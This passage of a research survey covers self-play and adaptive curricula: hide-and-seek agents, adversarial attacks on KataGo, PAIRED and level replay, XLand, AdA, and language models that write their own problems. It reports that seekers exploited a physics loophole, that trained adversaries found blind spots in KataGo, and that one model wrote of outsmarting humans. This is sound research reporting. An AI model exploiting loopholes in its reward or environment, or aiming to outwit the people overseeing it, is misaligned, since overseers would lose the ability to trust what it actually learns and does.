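| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
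| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later in training |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Riding a box, which they call "surfing", works because the simulation lets agents push themselves along even when they are not on the ground, so an agent that grabs the box beneath it carries the box with it. By exploiting this loophole in the physics, the seekers gave the hiders a new problem that nobody had designed.

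Runs that used too few examples in each update never reached the fourth stage, and fewer stages appeared when the layout was less random. The reward was a poor guide to what the agents had learned. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered how to stop surfing, probably because teams of one or two often had no time to lock every box.

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful beyond hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks in the same world. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents trained from scratch and with agents that had first been rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, a simple form of artificial curiosity. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both at locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse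 than the curious agents at keeping count of boxes that had gone out of sight. They took slightly longer than the agents trained from scratch to learn to build a shelter around an object, but reached the same final score.

The shelter result is surprising because hiders had spent most of their training building shelters. If they had learned a general method for enclosing a space, they should have had a head start. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse, and that the gains on other tasks came from better ways of representing the scene. The tests don't show whether the agents planned, since a planner whose goals were closely tied to hide-and-seek might also have struggled. But agents can clearly develop a long series of increasingly clever strategies while their skills remain narrow.

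### Where the pressure ends

Baker and colleagues think the hide-and-seek agents are unlikely to go beyond the six stages, because the boxes and ramps have only so many uses. A learning opponent can make a game harder only while there are better strategies left to find.

In a *solved* game, researchers know the result of perfect play. Noughts and crosses is a draw, so once both copies of the agent play it perfectly, they draw every game. Researchers have been analysing small Go boards by computer since at least 1972, and *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) adds results for new board sizes. An agent would eventually stop learning from self-play on a board small enough to master, as it did on the one-player board.

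Chess is too large to solve, but strong players believe perfect play leads to a draw. Draws can weaken the training signal long before play is perfect. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in its 100-game match against Stockfish. If two equal players draw a fraction d of their games, the variance of the score is (1 − d)/4. This is 0.25 with no draws, 0.07 with 72% draws, and 0.005 with 98% draws. The expected score is even in all three cases, so an even score alone does not guarantee a strong signal. AlphaZero can still learn from its search when games are drawn, but only while the search finds better moves than the network selects without it.

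Self-play can reach a different-looking dead end in games of chance and hidden choices. If two players each choose rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, their rewards keep varying from game to game. But neither player can do better against such an opponent by changing strategy, so the wins and losses are just noise.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Self-play can also leave serious weaknesses in a program that beats every human in normal play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found such weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained another agent, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. The adversary started against early versions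 of KataGo, because a beginner would have lost every game to the strongest, and faced stronger versions as it improved.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues blocked this strategy by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and trained another adversary.

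The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Wang and colleagues measured search in *visits*, the number of positions the program examines per move. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

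Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, yet the adversary beats KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

This cycle does not fit well with the spinning-top picture, in which players as strong as KataGo should rarely lose to weak ones. The picture may still hold for ordinary opponents. For most games, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled general search programs, none of which had been trained to find a particular opponent's weakness. They also warn that training methods can produce players that satisfy the training objective but are easy to exploit.

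In Go, a group of stones survives only while it has *liberties*, empty points next to it. In a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network may have learned a simple way of passing counts of liberties along a group, which gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases but fails on large rings. On this explanation, self-play produced too few rings for the network to learn a more accurate method. The developer was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right.

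If so, KataGo was relying on a heuristic that an opponent of equal strength never forced it to replace. Two copies misjudge a ring of stones in the same way, so neither is likely to attack one. Extra search helped, but it still relied on faulty evaluations. KataGo's success rate against itself stayed at one half throughout training, which kept it learning but did not determine which positions it learned about.

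KataGo's team then started a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained such rings. This stopped the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began winning again, taking 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly.

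| Defended program | Attack | Adversary's wins | Visits by the defended program |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
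| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, the program needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. The defences made attacks harder. Against the December 2023 version, for example, the new ring attack's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI. But every defended program still lost to at least one newly trained adversary, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring.

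The vision transformer had the same weakness without the convolutional design, which is evidence against the part of the developer's explanation that blames convolution. The other part, a shortage of suitable training games, remains plausible. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a single opponent with the same strength and way of thinking may discourage exploration, but they allow that the cause could be deep learning more generally.

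They suggest leagues as a possible remedy. Their nine rounds already resembled a small league, with one main agent and one exploiter. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had met, but not what their attacks had in common, although a person can explain the danger to a novice. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a league varied enough to fix this weakness could need a great deal of computing.

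## Tasks generated to match the agent's ability

In ordinary self-play, an agent practices on whatever positions arise in its games, so KataGo rarely encountered large rings of stones. Other methods choose or build tasks that the agent can nearly do.

### Alice and Bob

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained two policies, named Alice and Bob, to control the same simulated body but gave them different jobs. Alice goes first and sets a task by doing it, for example by crossing a room and switching off a light. In one version, the simulation then resets and Bob has to reach the state that Alice reached. In the other, Bob starts where Alice stopped and has to return everything to its original state.

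If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are:

R_A = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

R_B = −γ × t_B

The constant γ scales the rewards. Bob gets a higher reward for finishing sooner, and Alice gets a reward only if Bob takes longer than Alice did. Each round has a maximum length, and if Bob fails, t_B is set to the time remaining after Alice's turn.

Suppose γ is 1 and a round lasts at most 30 steps. If Alice takes 5 steps and Bob also needs 5, Alice earns nothing. If Bob needs 12, Alice earns 7, and if Bob fails, t_B is 25 and Alice earns 20. If Alice takes 14 steps, she earns only 2 even when Bob fails, because Bob had only 16 steps left. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't do, which is probably only a little beyond Bob's ability. In the version with a reset, the task is certainly possible, since Alice has just done it.

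In one experiment, Bob had to learn to walk between any two points in a hallway with 25 positions. An Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later slowed his learning, because random steps rarely lead far and Bob never practised long routes. Bob also learned slowly when trained directly on the final task, since early successes were rare. When Alice learned too, the tasks started short and grew longer. This worked about as well as a simpler method that gave the agent extra reward for visiting positions it had rarely seen.

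Sukhbaatar and colleagues also worked out where this game ends, assuming a finite number of states and no randomness. If Alice is still earning rewards, Bob is slower than necessary on some task and can improve. If Bob knows a slow route between two states, Alice can earn a reward by showing a faster one. When neither can improve, Bob knows the fastest route between any two states and Alice earns nothing, so the hallway has run out of useful tasks, much as a small Go board runs out of new strategies.

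### An adversary that builds levels

Alice can only set tasks within an environment that someone else has built. In *unsupervised environment design*, an algorithm chooses the environment too. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) starts from an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. A *level* is one complete choice of these settings.

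The simplest approach, *domain randomization*, draws the settings at random from a fixed, broad distribution throughout training. But randomly scattered blocks rarely form anything like a maze. Another approach trains an *adversary*, a policy that places the blocks. If the adversary is rewarded for lowering the agent's score, its best move is to wall off the goal completely, and the agent learns nothing.

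Dennis and colleagues reward the adversary for the agent's regret instead. For a policy π on a level θ, this is

Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*) − U_θ(π)

where U_θ is the expected total reward on that level and π* is the best possible policy for it. The table compares the two kinds of adversary on three invented levels, where reaching the goal is worth 1.

| Level | Best achievable reward | Agent's reward | Payoff for minimising the agent's reward | Payoff for maximising regret |
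|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: walls surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered: a straight path | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Learnable: a path around several corners | 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

The adversary that minimises reward gets its highest payoff, zero, from the impossible level. The adversary that maximises regret chooses the learnable level, because regret is zero on the impossible one, where no other policy could do better.

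In practice, nobody knows the best achievable reward on every new level. The method of Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the *antagonist*. The agent that the developer wants to train is the *protagonist*. Both make several attempts at each level, and the estimate is

Regret ≈ (antagonist's best reward) − (protagonist's average reward)

The adversary and the antagonist earn this amount, and the protagonist loses it. If the antagonist solves the learnable level at least once, the estimate is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is exactly right. If neither agent can solve a level yet, the estimate is zero, the same as for an impossible level. The adversary therefore has to find levels where the antagonist does better than the protagonist.

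When faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. As the protagonist catches up, the adversary has to make the levels harder. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the protagonist can't improve alone, and the adversary and antagonist can't improve together, then the protagonist's policy satisfies *minimax regret*, meaning that its worst-case regret is as low as possible. The proof does not guarantee that training will reach this state.

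The researchers tested agents on hand-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. On a labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of attempts, against 10% for agents trained with a reward-minimising adversary and none for those trained on random levels. On the hardest maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, ten by each of five agents, but the generated levels also suggest that PAIRED works better, since the shortest route to the goal kept getting longer under PAIRED and did not under the other two methods.

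An earlier system, POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), evolved populations of terrains and simulated walkers together and moved walkers between terrains. According to Dennis and colleagues, POET discards terrains that miss a reward threshold set by hand, while PAIRED adjusts difficulty by comparing two agents. They also object that POET wastes a lot of computation by testing every walker on every new terrain.

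### Storing useful random levels

PAIRED's adversary has to learn to build good levels while the agents learn to solve them. *Prioritized Level Replay* avoids this by generating levels at random and keeping the most useful ones. As Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) describe it in *No Regrets*, the agent tries new random levels, a formula scores each one, and the highest-scoring levels are stored. The agent then trains on stored levels, favoring those with high scores and those it has not tried recently. In a variant called Robust PLR, the agent trains only on stored levels and uses its attempts at new ones only for scoring.

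Several methods build on this one. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) explains that ACCEL explores similar levels by making small changes to stored ones, such as moving an object. MAESTRO, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes, combines environment design with self-play by also considering regret when it chooses opponents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies regret-based selection to wrongly learned goals.

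Without an antagonist, the scoring formula has to estimate regret from a single agent. One common formula takes the highest reward the agent has earned on the level and subtracts the reward its network predicts. Another averages the amounts by which results exceeded the network's predictions. The accuracy of both estimates depends on how accurate those predictions are.

Rutherford and colleagues tested these formulas on a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles using a laser sensor. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from ones the robot never solved to ones it always solved. The first formula did not correlate with the variance measure p(1 − p) but correlated slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels the robot could already solve. The second was weakly related to the variance measure, but it was so noisy that mastered levels often got high scores too. The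 researchers suspect that the predictions were poor because the robot could sense so little of its surroundings.

For levels known to be solvable, regret could be measured more directly as 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. Selecting levels by this measure worked well, which suggests that the problem lay in the earlier estimates of regret, not in using regret to select levels. Without a check for solvability, the same measure did badly because impossible levels got the highest scores.

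Regret and the variance measure also give opposite ratings to a solvable level that the agent always fails. The level's regret is 1, the highest possible value, but its variance is zero, so it offers no learning signal yet.

Rutherford and colleagues therefore selected levels by p(1 − p). Their method, Sampling For Learnability, typically tries 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest values. The agent then trains on an equal mix of these and new random levels before the next selection. With four robots moving at once, Sampling For Learnability beat all the other methods, while the regret-based methods did no better than random sampling. With one robot, all the methods had similar average success rates on random levels, and Sampling For Learnability did better only on the levels that each method's agents found hardest. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended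 Worlds* (2026) has since adopted this variance measure for the same reasons.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

Learning can stall even when regret is measured exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm, so it has to guess. It earns 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, for an average of 0. A policy that knew the answer would earn 1, so the agent's regret is 1, and practice can't reduce it.

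Suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which the agent could learn to solve and which give a reward of at most 0.9. Regret on these mazes can't exceed 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes. The agent satisfies minimax regret, because nothing can lower its worst-case regret, but it may never learn to solve an ordinary maze. A method that selects tasks with success rates near one half could also select T-mazes by mistake, since an agent that guesses at random succeeds half the time.

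The remedy of Beukman and colleagues, ReMiDi, trains in rounds:

1. The first round is ordinary regret-based training, which continues until worst-case regret stops falling.
2. The algorithm then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise on the levels chosen so far.
3. In the next round, the adversary can choose only levels that the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones, and the process repeats.

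In the example, the adversary uses up the T-mazes in the first round and must then move on to ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues proved that if each round runs until neither side can improve, later rounds leave regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never raise the worst-case regret on the rest.

They also built a game with 64 levers, only one of which was correct. On some levels the agent could see which one. On others this was hidden, so the agent had to guess, and the reward or penalty was ten times larger. A random guess on a hidden level earns −9.7 on average and the best possible reward is 10, so regret is 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret is at most 2. Robust PLR, using exact regret, trained almost entirely on the hidden levels, and its agent failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent did equally badly on the hidden levels but solved all the visible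 ones.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce the problem, and they say it had not been serious in many earlier benchmarks. In some benchmarks, a single policy can do well on every level. In others, the estimates of regret were too crude for the adversary to keep finding the hopeless levels, so better estimates could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi requires knowing which sequences of observations can occur on which levels. Beukman and colleagues could work this out exactly for their small tests, but that would be impractical in many larger environments.

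### XLand's three tests for a task

DeepMind's XLand project used adaptive task selection on a much larger scale. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator of three-dimensional worlds with ramps, platforms and movable objects, along with games for up to three players. A goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent sees the world from its own position and receives a description of its goal. A game lasts 900 steps, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step at which its goal is met.

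Most tasks from such a generator are too easy or too hard for any given agent. XLand therefore screens each proposed task by running the agent on it ten times, and doing the same with a *control policy* that acts at random. The agent trains on the task only if it passes three tests:

| Test | Example of a threshold | What the test removes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is unlikely to score highly | The agent never scores above 450 in ten attempts | Tasks the agent has mastered |
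| The agent is likely to beat the control policy | The agent beats it by at least 2 points in all ten attempts | Impossible tasks and tasks far beyond the agent |
| The control policy does badly | Random actions average less than 5 points | Tasks that require no skill |

A solvable task on which the agent always scores zero has high regret, but XLand's second test rejects it until the agent starts to do better than chance.

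Thresholds that help an agent early in training may later stop it from improving. Stooke and colleagues let the thresholds evolve by training several agents at once, each with its own thresholds. From time to time, the system compared two agents on a separate set of tasks. If one was clearly better, the system replaced the other with a copy of it and slightly changed the copy's thresholds. Researchers call this *population-based training*.

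Agents are hard to compare when some tasks offer hundreds of points and others only a few. Stooke and colleagues divided each score by an estimate of the best achievable score on that task, based on the best mixture of agents trained so far. They then ranked each agent's results from worst to best, so that its 10th percentile was the score it matched or exceeded on about 90% of tasks. In the later stages, one agent could replace another only if it was at least as good at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and better at one of them, so an agent could not win by excelling at a few tasks and failing the rest.

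### Five generations

Stooke and colleagues repeated the whole process for five generations. Each generation started with new networks, which at first learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. That agent also joined the pool of opponents and partners, so the games became harder in the same way as in AlphaStar's league.

To encourage exploration, agents in the first two generations earned a reward for achieving their goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. This resembled the Alice and Bob setup, with one agent playing both roles. After two generations, the best agent scored at least one point on 91% of the test tasks, a measure that Stooke and colleagues call *participation*. But it did not yet play well, and its 10th percentile was only 23%.

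The remaining generations trained on the ordinary reward. By the fifth generation, participation was 95%, the 10th percentile had risen to 82%, and the median had risen from 79% to 112%. The median can exceed 100% because the scale is based on earlier agents' performance, not perfect play. The agent scored zero only on tasks that a human could not solve either, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object.

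The selected tasks changed as the agents improved. From the third generation on, opponents became stronger, games became more competitive, and goals offered fewer alternative ways to succeed. These trends resulted from applying the tests to more capable agents, and nobody had programmed them.

### What happened when parts were removed

Stooke and colleagues tested agents learning from scratch with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes part of a system to see how much it matters. The full method, with task selection and the exploration reward, reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Participation fell significantly as they removed task selection, then part of the exploration reward, then all of it. An agent with neither aid learned nothing useful, but this failure can't be attributed to the lack of task selection alone.

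A second ablation resembled the third generation, training each agent for 20 billion steps and using the 10th percentile as the measure. Replacing population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Stooke and colleagues then also replaced the part of the network that evaluates alternative ways of meeting a goal, and the score fell by about another 30%. Finally, removing task selection cut the score by about 65%.

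The first two removals were cumulative, but the starting point for the third is unclear because Stooke and colleagues say only that they kept other aspects constant. If the 65% reduction is relative to the full method, an agent without task selection scored 35% as high as the full method. If all three reductions compound, the last agent scored 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.35, or about 20%, as high, and was missing three components. Removing task selection caused the largest drop on either reading, but the 65% does not measure task selection's share of XLand's success.

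In a third comparison, they kept training the fourth generation after the fifth had started. The fifth, which began as a new network with a good teacher, overtook the fourth even though both had trained for the same length of time.

### General heuristics

The XLand agents coped with some games they had not seen in training, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Stooke and colleagues describe what the agents had learned as "general heuristic behaviours".

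In one task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up, a situation that the training generator could not produce. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues say that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may simply have learned to disturb its surroundings when nothing else works.

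In the other example, the agent had to place three cubes so that the purple one was near the other two, which had to be apart from each other. It moved the cubes around for almost a minute until they happened to be arranged correctly, then stopped. The agent receives no information about its reward, so it must have recognised from what it saw that it had met the goal.

A general rule of changing things until the goal holds, then leaving them alone, would produce the same behaviour. This rule works in a huge range of tasks without any planning. XLand is therefore evidence that a broad, adaptive supply of tasks can produce general behaviour, but much weaker evidence of planning.

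### Task selection in AdA

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, often had to discover the rules of each world as it played. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by the company's Adaptive Agents Team, describes rules such as one that makes two objects vanish when they touch and a new one appear in their place. AdA got several tries at the same task and remembered its earlier attempts, so it could experiment first and use what it found later.

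The team compared uniform random sampling with two other ways of selecting tasks from the same pool. One used a version of XLand's tests in which the control policy did nothing instead of acting at random. The other adapted Prioritized Level Replay, keeping an archive of tasks on which the agent's estimated regret was high and replacing the lowest-scoring task whenever a new one scored higher. The team scored each task only on the agent's last try, to find tasks that were still difficult after the agent had a chance to experiment.

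Both methods did much better than uniform sampling, with less training and less computing. Level replay did better than the other method, particularly when the agent had many tries. Each result comes from a single training run, though the team had found little variation between runs. Under both methods, the agent started on simpler tasks and moved to more complex ones, although neither method measured complexity.

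This comparison tests adaptation directly, because all three agents drew on the same varied pool. Variety also mattered, since with adaptive selection, agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million. The difference was greater for the larger network.

AdA improved over successive tries about as quickly as human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. Its designers had built in a component that learns to predict rewards and actions up to four steps into the future, so the result doesn't show that the curriculum taught AdA to look ahead.

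### Comparisons with random sampling

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels. The levels came in a fixed order, and each attempt began at the first level and continued until the agent failed, rarely later than the twentieth. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

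The experiment is strong evidence against training on a few fixed levels. It did not test adaptive curricula, because it compared a fixed sequence with a fixed broad distribution. In a related test, Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

In many of the games, training on more levels also raised scores on the training levels themselves. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an "implicit curriculum". A large random collection includes easy levels, and what an agent learns on them can help with harder ones. Random sampling can therefore give some of the benefit of a curriculum without adapting to the agent.

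In Sokoban, a player solves a puzzle by pushing boxes onto target squares. Feng, Gomes and Selman (2021), in *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances*, worked on 225 puzzles that the best specialised programs had failed to solve. They made easier versions of each puzzle by keeping only some of its boxes and target squares. Their program kept a running average h of its results on each version, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and scored each new result by (result − h)². If h is close to the true success rate p, this score averages p(1 − p), so the program came to favour versions that it solved only some of the time.

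With uniform sampling, the program solved 72 of the 225 puzzles. Adaptive selection raised the number to 115. Training on all the unsolved puzzles together raised it to 146, and adding 3,137 other puzzles raised it to 179. Adaptation therefore added 43 solutions and the extra variety added 64, though the order in which Feng and colleagues made the improvements may have affected both numbers. As with AlphaZero, planning was built into the program rather than learned in training.

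More recent results raise doubts about how much of the benefit comes from adapting tasks to the agent. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) compared 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs for each combination. Each level was a patch of ground whose difficulty ranged from 0 (flat) to 1 (the full range of slopes, stairs, gaps and blocks). All the methods trained the same kind of network for the same number of steps.

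Gilewicz and colleagues included three kinds of random sampling, none of which adapted to the robot. One was the usual sampling from the full range, one drew only easy levels, at difficulty 0.1, and one drew levels of every difficulty between 0 and 1. The most successful adaptive method was a simple promotion rule from robotics, which made the ground harder when at least half of a group of robots succeeded and easier when they covered too little distance.

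The table gives success rates for two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour. "Random" means random levels at difficulty 0.25, and "new" means stairs, trenches and other structured terrain that no method had used in training.

| Training method | Go1, random | Go1, new | Barkour, random | Barkour, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random sampling, easy levels only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
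| Random sampling, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Promotion rule | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

On the random test levels, randomly sampling easy levels worked almost as well as the promotion rule. Most of the promotion rule's advantage over full-range sampling on those levels therefore came from practising on easy levels rather than from adjusting difficulty to the robot's progress.

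Adaptation made more difference on new terrain. The promotion rule beat easy-level sampling by 7 percentage points on Go1 and 14.5 on Barkour, and it beat mixed-difficulty sampling by 3 points on Go1 and 9 on Barkour. It was not the best method everywhere. On a third robot, mixed-difficulty sampling was among the best methods in all four tests that Gilewicz and colleagues ran, and on a fourth, Spot, all 14 methods were within 4 points of one another on the random levels.

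Across the five robots and four tests, the promotion rule was among the best methods in 13 of 20 cases and ACCEL in 11. Full-range random sampling was never among the best, even on full-difficulty levels, which were what it had trained on. Robust PLR wasn't either, though it beat full-range sampling on Go1 and Barkour. PAIRED had done well in mazes, but with these walking robots it was among the best only once, on Spot, and it needed about twice as much computing time because it also had to train the antagonist.

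These results weaken the evidence from XLand and AdA for adaptive selection. Both projects compared it with uniform sampling from a pool in which many tasks were too hard to learn from, and a fixed distribution with more easy tasks might have narrowed the gap. Zeng and colleagues' language models are a partial counterexample, because adaptive difficulty still outperformed fixed ranges that included easy problems. On Go1 and Barkour, success rates were still rising when training ended after a billion steps, so longer runs could change the ranking.

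## Language models that write their own training problems

A language model can write a new problem about almost anything, whereas level generators like XLand's can only rearrange the pieces their designers supplied. A model that sets its own training problems should therefore never run short of them. In this form of self-play, the *proposer* writes problems and the *solver* tries to solve them. Alice's tasks for Bob were known to be solvable because she had just done them herself. A proposer can write a problem that has no solution, or attach a wrong answer to one, so this method needs a way to check the answers.

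### One cycle of Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one language model in both roles and Python as the checker. Each task is based on a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. For example, a program that adds up the even numbers in a list turns the input 3, 4, 6 into the output 10. The solver sees part of the task and has to supply the rest.

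| Task | The solver sees | The solver supplies | Python's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | Output | Does it equal the real output? |
| Abduction | Program and output | Input | Does the program turn it into that output? |
| Induction | Half of a set of input-output pairs and a short description | Program | Does it work on the hidden half? |

A cycle for a deduction or abduction task runs as follows:

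1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and a request for something different. It writes a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects the task if the program fails, uses certain risky software packages or gives two different outputs. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver attempts the task several times, and Python checks each answer.
4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the attempts all succeeded or all failed.
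5. An update changes the shared network in both roles, and the new task joins the store of examples.

If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.875 when one succeeds and 0.5 when four do, so the reward is highest for the hardest tasks the solver can still solve. But a very hard task will probably produce no successes, which gives a reward of zero. If the true success rate is p, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. As the solver improves, the reward for old tasks falls and the proposer has to write harder ones.

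Zhao and colleagues supplied only one program, which returns its input unchanged. But the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code.

Training on code alone raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, but several models trained on mathematics problems scored higher in mathematics. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 13.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones were still improving.

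Steering the difficulty mattered less than one might expect. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, without rewarding the proposer, the combined average fell by 1.4 points. When they stopped showing the proposer its earlier tasks, the average fell by 3 points, perhaps because the new tasks were less varied.

The trained models often added comments to their code that read like step-by-step plans, but these comments do not show that the models were planning. A model from a different family, Llama, once wrote that its aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues flagged this as a safety concern but did not investigate where it came from.

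### R-Zero and the majority vote

Python can't check the answer to a mathematics problem written in ordinary language. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model in turn, one as the proposer and the other as the solver. The solver answers each problem several times, and its most common answer counts as correct, so the method needs no outside checker.

According to *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026), the proposer's reward is the smaller of a and 1 − a, where a is the share of answers that match the most common one. If five of ten answers agree, the reward is 0.5. If nine agree, the reward is zero, because R-Zero accepts only problems with a between 0.3 and 0.7. The reward is also reduced for problems whose wording overlaps with others in the same batch. The proposer then writes a large set of problems,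 and the solver trains on those within the accepted range.

Huang and colleagues report that the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score by 6.49 points on mathematics tests and 7.54 points on general reasoning tests. They also report that an 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.81 points on general reasoning after three rounds.

The gains can fade quickly. Dineen and colleagues ran a slightly modified R-Zero for five rounds instead of three, because the best score did not always come in the last round. The smaller model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 30.1% to 38.3%, but the larger model's rose only from 38.9% to 39.4%.

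One weakness of rewarding disagreement among the solver's answers is that they can disagree for reasons other than difficulty. Suppose a problem asks how many ways five friends can sit around a table, without saying whether rotating everyone by one seat counts as a new arrangement. The answer is 120 if it does and 24 if it doesn't. If the solver gives each answer half the time, the proposer earns the highest possible reward for a badly written problem.

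A majority can also be wrong. If six of ten attempts contain the same mistake, training rewards those six and makes the mistake more likely next time. In the experiments by Dineen and colleagues, the share of problems with correct answers fell from 56–81% in the first round to about 32–39% in the last.

### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good reward can make up for bad problems. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted their outputs. When switched on, a filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

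The solver was rewarded either for matching Python's output or for the share of its 16 answers that agreed. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver did badly, judged against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language of 15 operations, in which every valid expression evaluates to a single whole number.

| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
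|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
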